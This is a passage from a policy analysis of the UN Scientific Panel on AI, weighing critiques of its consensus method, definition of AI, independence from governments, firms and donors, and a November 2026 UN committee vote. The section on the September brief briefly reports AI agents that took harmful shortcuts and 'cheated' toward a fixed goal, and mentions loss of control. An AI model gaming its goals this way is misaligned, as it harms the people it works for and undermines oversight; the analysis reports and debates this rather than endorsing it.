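The most detailed criticism of the Panel's method comes from Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. They argue that the Panel has a mandate to document disagreements but obscured them by presenting a broad consensus. They want it to publish competing views, explain how it reaches decisions when members disagree, and use standard terms for how certain each finding is.

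This criticism is largely right. The Panel reports disagreement among outside researchers, especially economists, but it does not identify where its own members differed or state its confidence in each finding. Ressa's account of the drafting is a partial answer. She said the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation, so the text moved towards the centre. That may keep out exaggerated claims, but it can also remove a well-supported minority view.

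Tucker and colleagues also object that the Panel criticises developers for testing their own systems but relies heavily on evidence from developers or organisations close to them. The objection is strongest for the report's discussion of cyberattacks, which draws on Anthropic's own account of its Mythos model, and for its figures on how many people use chatbots. It is weaker for the main measures of progress, since METR and the research group Epoch AI, which compiled many of the test scores, do not develop the leading models. The Panel could have answered much of the objection by marking which figures came from developers.

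The critics' complaint that the Panel did not explain how it ranked its topics is also fair, but their claim that it treats everyday harms and inequality much more thinly is harder to support. The chapters on human rights and on culture and children are about as long as the one on security, though the most advanced AI is prominent in the opening overview. The September brief is a better example for the critics. In July the Panel named the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments as possible subjects for briefs, but it then chose loss of control, on which Bengio has long campaigned. The Panel had also promised to respond to pressing issues as they arose, and the OpenAI incident was one, but a short explanation of the choice would have helped.

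Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, criticises the report's definition of AI. The Panel describes AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", without mentioning the people who build them. Salvaggio compares this wording with definitions from the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, and the European Union:

| Definition | Wording on objectives | Wording on design |
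|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | "human-defined objectives" | "designed to operate" with varying autonomy |
| OECD, 2023 | "explicit or implicit objectives" | None |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | "explicit or implicit objectives" | "designed to operate" with varying autonomy |
| The Panel, 2026 | None | None |

The comparison shows that the wording changed, but the effect of the change is less certain. A manufacturer can be liable for a car even if the definition of a car doesn't mention manufacturers. The Panel writes elsewhere that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm, a sentence that Salvaggio praises. Bengio also told reporters in July that the technology "is developed by humans under societal rules and incentives". The omission would matter more if legislators copied the definition into law, because it could then be harder to establish who set a system's objectives.

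### Criticisms of the brief

The September brief prompted a similar objection. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the Panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical fault in the model. In their view, the agents behaved as their developers had built them to, taking harmful shortcuts because they had a fixed goal and no legitimate way to reach it. Tucker and colleagues would rather rely on companies' legal liability than on contested claims about catastrophe.

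The Panel's position is closer to theirs than this suggests. Its press release calls the neglect of basic cybersecurity the "immediate lesson", and the brief discusses liability, including how hard it is to prove causation and the possibility that losses could be too large for one firm to cover. The two explanations are also compatible. A company can be careless in containing a system that behaves in ways nobody intended, and engineers would still need to learn how to prevent that behaviour even if the company had to pay for the damage.

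The critics' objection to the brief's language is stronger. The brief includes a disclaimer that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour and do not imply humanlike minds. But Tucker and colleagues quote a later passage in which agents "willingly took the risk" of receiving no reward for the benefit of their group. The disclaimer does not cover the claim that the agents acted willingly, and their written output is weak evidence for it.

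The brief handles disagreement better than the July report. It says that some experts consider human extinction plausible while others dismiss it as highly unlikely, and that no reliable estimate exists. The October critics object that this apparently neutral position still serves to justify concern. But it is close to what they asked for in the July article they co-wrote, which was to present competing views on a question that researchers have not settled.

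### The International AI Safety Report

Before the Panel existed, governments already had a scientific assessment of AI in the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also chairs. That report grew out of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Its second full edition came out in February 2026, with contributions from more than 100 experts. Like the Panel's report, it makes no policy recommendations. It focuses on general-purpose AI and its risks, while the Panel also covers benefits and systems built for one task, such as diagnosing a disease.

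The International AI Safety Report had a fuller review process. Its outside reviewers included research institutes, civil-society groups, and companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Company reviewers can correct technical mistakes, but they can also argue for softer wording.

The Panel's assessment partly relies on the earlier one, which it cites for the evidence dilemma, the weakness of developers' self-testing and the shortcomings of governance instruments. Governments should therefore not treat agreement between the two on these points as independent confirmation.

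The Panel adds most where its remit is wider. Its chapter on culture, for example, covers errors in machine translation into Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. One system turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

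## How independent the Panel is, compared with the IPCC

Governments, technology companies and the UN all have reasons to influence what the Panel writes. The Panel is best protected from governments, which have no say over its text. Its independence from companies and the UN is harder to judge because it has published little about its members' interests, its working rules or its finances.

### Governments

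The members of the IPCC are governments. They meet in a plenary to adopt the IPCC's rules and decide what each report will cover. Scientists then write the report over a cycle of six to seven years, and outside experts and governments comment on the drafts. Governments then meet to approve, sentence by sentence, the summary for policymakers, which is the short version that most officials read. Because the IPCC works by consensus, one determined government can hold up a sentence. But the scientists attend the meeting, and the summary has to stay consistent with their chapters.

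No government is a member of the Panel. Its members are UN "experts on mission", a legal status for people who work for the UN without being its staff. According to the preliminary report, each has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source, and the Panel had "full discretion" over what went into the report. The UN's FAQ says the findings are "not subject to UN review or approval".

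| | IPCC | The Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Governments | 40 experts in their personal capacity |
| Reporting cycle | Six to seven years | One year, with thematic briefs in between |
| Rules of procedure | Governments adopt them in plenary | The Panel has to write its own |
| Governments' role in the text | They comment on drafts and approve the summary line by line | None |
| Members' or authors' interests | Confidential declarations, which a standing committee reviews | Members must disclose them, but the report includes no declarations |

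Governments can still influence the Panel indirectly. They appoint its members, can change or end its mandate, and set the date of the Global Dialogue, which left the Panel about three months for its first report. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) objects that the Panel does not control this calendar, and finds it unclear whether states filter the Panel's findings. The FAQ's statement about review and approval largely answers that question, although it is the UN's own description.

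The lack of written rules is a more serious gap. The IPCC's plenary decides how authors prepare reports, settle disagreements and handle conflicts of interest. States could not agree on such rules for the Panel and adopted a "vague resolution out of political expediency", as Oweke puts it in his Council on Foreign Relations article. He writes that the Co-Chairs and Vice-Chairs must now write and administer the rules themselves. The UN lists no Vice-Chairs, so for now this falls to the Co-Chairs, Bengio and Ressa. They have more freedom than the IPCC's leaders, but outsiders have no published rules to hold them to.

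### What states wanted

The dispute over nominations was part of a wider disagreement about government influence. The developing countries' bloc also wanted what Oweke calls a "tenuous link" through which governments could guide the Panel's administration and governance, and developed countries opposed that too. When the Assembly adopted the resolution, Denmark's representative said the EU had consistently prioritised the Panel's scientific independence, according to the UN's record of the meeting.

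Each side's position probably reflected where it already had influence. Developing countries have a large majority in the General Assembly but few leading AI laboratories, so a link to governments was one of their surest ways to shape the Panel's work. Rich countries could expect their scientists to be well represented on a panel of experts, and the Western group did get 15 of the 40 seats.

During the talks, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), researchers at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, proposed a compromise in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*. Experts would write the annual report, and a council of 40 member states would approve it, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds majority. A state that disliked a passage could record its dissent in a footnote, but it would need two-thirds of the council to change the experts' wording. The council would also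 approve the list of experts.

If all 40 states voted, a change would need 27 votes. No single government could block a sentence, as one can at the IPCC, and 14 states could stop the others from changing the experts' text. But 14 states could also withhold approval from the whole report, which is a weakness. Morse and colleagues accept some political intervention because they think states that help approve a report are more likely to publicise it and act on it. They reject the IPCC's consensus rule because an AI panel would cover a broader range of issues than earlier scientific panels and would have to report every year.

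### Is government approval worth its price?

The argument for keeping governments away from the text, as the Panel does, has four steps:

1. Governments are more likely to accept findings that they have approved.
2. Governments that can change the wording will weaken findings they dislike, and readers will then trust the report less.
3. Approval takes time, and findings about AI go out of date faster than findings about the climate.
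4. For AI, the loss of credibility and speed outweighs the gain in acceptance.

The IPCC's record gives mixed support to the claim about acceptance. In 2021 its member governments, including those of major oil exporters, agreed that it was "unequivocal" that human influence had warmed the planet, and having approved that sentence, they would find it hard to dispute. But in December 2018 the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to let a UN climate conference "welcome" the IPCC's report on 1.5°C of warming, two months after the IPCC's member governments had approved its summary.

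The claim about credibility is stronger. In 2014 governments removed charts from an IPCC summary that showed emissions by countries' income group, a sensitive subject in negotiations over who should cut emissions. The full report kept the material, so the removal affected only the summary, which is the part most policymakers read. Tucker and colleagues call line-by-line approval the IPCC's "sharpest independence problem", more serious than its funding.

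Speed is the weakest part of the argument. An IPCC approval meeting usually lasts a week or two in a cycle of six or seven years. Most of the cycle goes into writing and reviewing drafts, and the review is a large part of what makes the reports credible. The Panel gained much of its speed by skipping outside review, which it could have held without giving governments any power over the text. IPBES, the IPCC's counterpart for biodiversity, has a cycle of about three years, according to Oweke, even though governments approve its summaries too. Approval might still cause long delays if governments deadlocked, and Oweke notes that the IPCC's approval procedures have become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

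On balance, the Panel is probably better off without line-by-line government approval, mainly because governments might remove findings. One of its central findings is that computing power and leading models are concentrated in the United States and China. Under a consensus rule, either country could have kept that sentence out of a summary. The drawback is that no government has endorsed the Panel's findings, so any government can ignore them without contradicting itself.

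### Companies

States disagreed much less about the influence of companies. Oweke reports wide agreement that the Panel needed protection from large technology firms, which fund much of AI research and so steer it towards commercial uses and away from effects on society. He doubts the protection will work, because four members have their main jobs at large US technology firms, some of which are accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their own employees.

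Members must disclose all financial, professional or personal interests that could create a conflict. The FAQ presents this as the main safeguard of the Panel's impartiality but does not explain who reads the disclosures or what happens when a member has a conflict. The preliminary report includes no declarations. The UN's short biographies give members' main posts, but a professor may also hold shares, consult for a company or run a laboratory the company funds. The count of four could therefore understate the Panel's ties to industry.

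It also leaves out companies outside the United States. Neznamov works for Sberbank, whose group develops the GigaChat language models. The preliminary report cites a company post about GigaChat and a trade-press article on the accuracy of a GigaChat-based health assistant. It also cites sources about many other developers, including a blog post by Google's chief executive. There is no evidence that Neznamov chose the GigaChat sources, but without published declarations or a rule on when members must step aside, readers cannot tell whether he helped to assess his employer's products.

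Tucker and colleagues describe how other international bodies handle experts' declarations of interests. The European Medicines Agency, which evaluates medicines for the EU, publishes individual experts' declarations in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses experts' interests ahead of meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps individual declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. Tucker and colleagues want the Panel to follow the European Medicines Agency because the Panel warns about the concentration of power in AI. Following the IPCC would be a smaller step, but it would still require a review committee, and the Panel has not announced one.

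Morse and colleagues would have gone further and barred current employees of companies and governments, and consultants who receive substantial pay from either, from the main expert committee. Companies would have contributed through a separate advisory council, and each working group could have included up to three experts with industry ties. The ban would have removed the most obvious conflicts of interest, but it would also have excluded people with direct knowledge of how companies build AI. Some of the members excluded would be hard to replace, such as Microsoft's Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, one of the few who work in Africa. The Panel would lose less expertise by publishing declarations of interest than by imposing a ban.

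### The UN and the donors

Governments also wanted to protect the Panel from the UN. Oweke describes UN agencies that compete for mandates and shrinking donor money, lobby governments for wording that favours them, and interpret UN rules to suit themselves. Governments therefore wanted the UN to give the Panel only administrative and logistical help. They also did not want the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the Secretariat, and preferred to draw on an inter-agency working group of UN bodies that deal with AI.

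The Office's head, Amandeep Gill, coordinates the Secretariat anyway, and the Office's staff handle coordination, fundraising, logistics and communications. The states' preference had some effect, because the preliminary report also credits three editing and drafting staff from the United Nations University and nine rapporteurs from other parts of the UN, including UNESCO, the International Telecommunication Union and the UN human rights office. But the Office also helped review the candidates for the Panel, so it has had a part in choosing the members as well as supporting their work.

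The FAQ calls the Secretariat's role "enabling" and states that it does not direct the scientific work. The role includes "other substantive support as requested by the Panel", which is more than the logistics that states had in mind. The main safeguard is that the three drafting staff answer to the Panel on the content of the text and to their university only on administrative matters. The note describing this arrangement does not mention the nine rapporteurs. Some of them come from agencies with their own AI policies, including UNESCO, which has issued a recommendation on the ethics of AI. Nothing suggests that the rapporteurs pushed their agencies' views, but the Panel could easily extend the same rule to them.

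The Panel also depends on donors. The resolution provides for Secretariat support within existing resources, with no new money from the Assembly. The Secretariat thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose money comes from the technology sector. It writes that without these donors the Panel "would not have been able to carry out its responsibilities".

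Tucker and colleagues note that the Secretariat does not publish how much each donor gave, how much of it was money rather than help in kind, or whether any conditions applied. They say this is not evidence of capture, but they find it awkward that three rich governments and a fund built on technology wealth pay for a body that warns about the concentration of AI in rich countries and large firms. The Panel's reliance on so few donors matters more than who they are. If one of the four withdrew after an unwelcome report, the Panel might struggle to replace the money, and its members presumably know this.

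### Proposed remedies

Tucker and colleagues propose five remedies. Two are the changes they want in the Panel's reports, a published method and open disagreement. The other three go beyond the text of the reports:

- the Panel should publish meeting summaries, records of deliberation, the evidence it receives and its responses to expert feedback
- member states and the UN Secretariat should publish members' interests and the amounts and conditions of donations, and set up a standing committee with rules on when members must step aside
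- member states and the Secretariat should also pool donations so that no government's money pays for a particular output, and separate the scientific work from the Secretariat

The authors disclose their interests at the end of the article. Dignum sat on the High-Level Advisory Body that recommended the Panel, and their publisher, Tech Policy Press, has received money from the Omidyar Network.

Publishing members' interests and donors' contributions should come first, because it would take little work and the Secretariat should already have most of the information. Whether to publish full records of deliberation is a harder decision, because a member from a country that punishes dissent might speak less freely if officials at home could read who said what. That would make the Panel less independent of governments. Summaries without names would avoid most of this problem.

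The September brief was somewhat open about disagreement. But the Panel does not appear to have published rules of procedure since the July article, despite the United Kingdom's request in February.

### The November 2026 vote

In late November 2026, the General Assembly's Second Committee approved a Russian draft resolution on the UN's work on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which draws on the UN press release *Second Committee Approves 13 Resolutions, amid Divisions over AI Governance, International Trade*. All member states discuss economic and development questions in this committee before the full Assembly decides. Russian media, including the newspaper Kommersant (2026), report 42 abstentions, but this does not affect the result.

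The draft mainly expresses support for the Panel. The Russian legal news agency RAPSI (2026) reports that the draft is meant to take stock of the first year of the Panel and the Global Dialogue "in an intergovernmental format" and to confirm that states support both. The draft also affirms the UN's central role in discussions of civilian AI and calls for technology transfer, stronger "digital sovereignty" and a smaller digital divide. None of these accounts mentions a new task for the Panel or any government control over its findings.

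The objections were mostly about other things. The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said it departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN digital process before substantive talks had begun. That process was probably the 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, since the resolution that created the Panel already provides for consultations to feed into that review (CADE, *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel*). Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural.

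Russia's deputy UN ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said opponents of the draft had complained of parallel negotiations, selective quotation from the Dialogue's summary and too much attention to open-source technology. He replied that Russia had removed the most contentious passages during the talks, and he accused some opponents of resisting help for developing countries. The draft's supporters included large developing countries such as Brazil, China, Egypt and India, according to the Russian parliament's newspaper, Parlamentskaya Gazeta (2026). But Zambia abstained because developing countries had no secured funding to take part properly in the second Dialogue.

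The vote was therefore not a judgement on the Panel. Of the Panel's three donor governments, Japan voted against the text, even though it supports the Panel, and Germany and Spain belong to the EU, which objected. But the vote shows how easily the Panel can become part of a wider dispute. States created the Panel by consensus and appointed its members with only two votes against, but 15 months after its creation they could not agree on a text about its first year. Only 58% of the votes for or against the text were in favour, short of the two-thirds that Morse and colleagues would have required for a report.

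Mexico voted for the draft but asked states to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the Panel and the Dialogue. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December, and no vote had been reported by 5 December.
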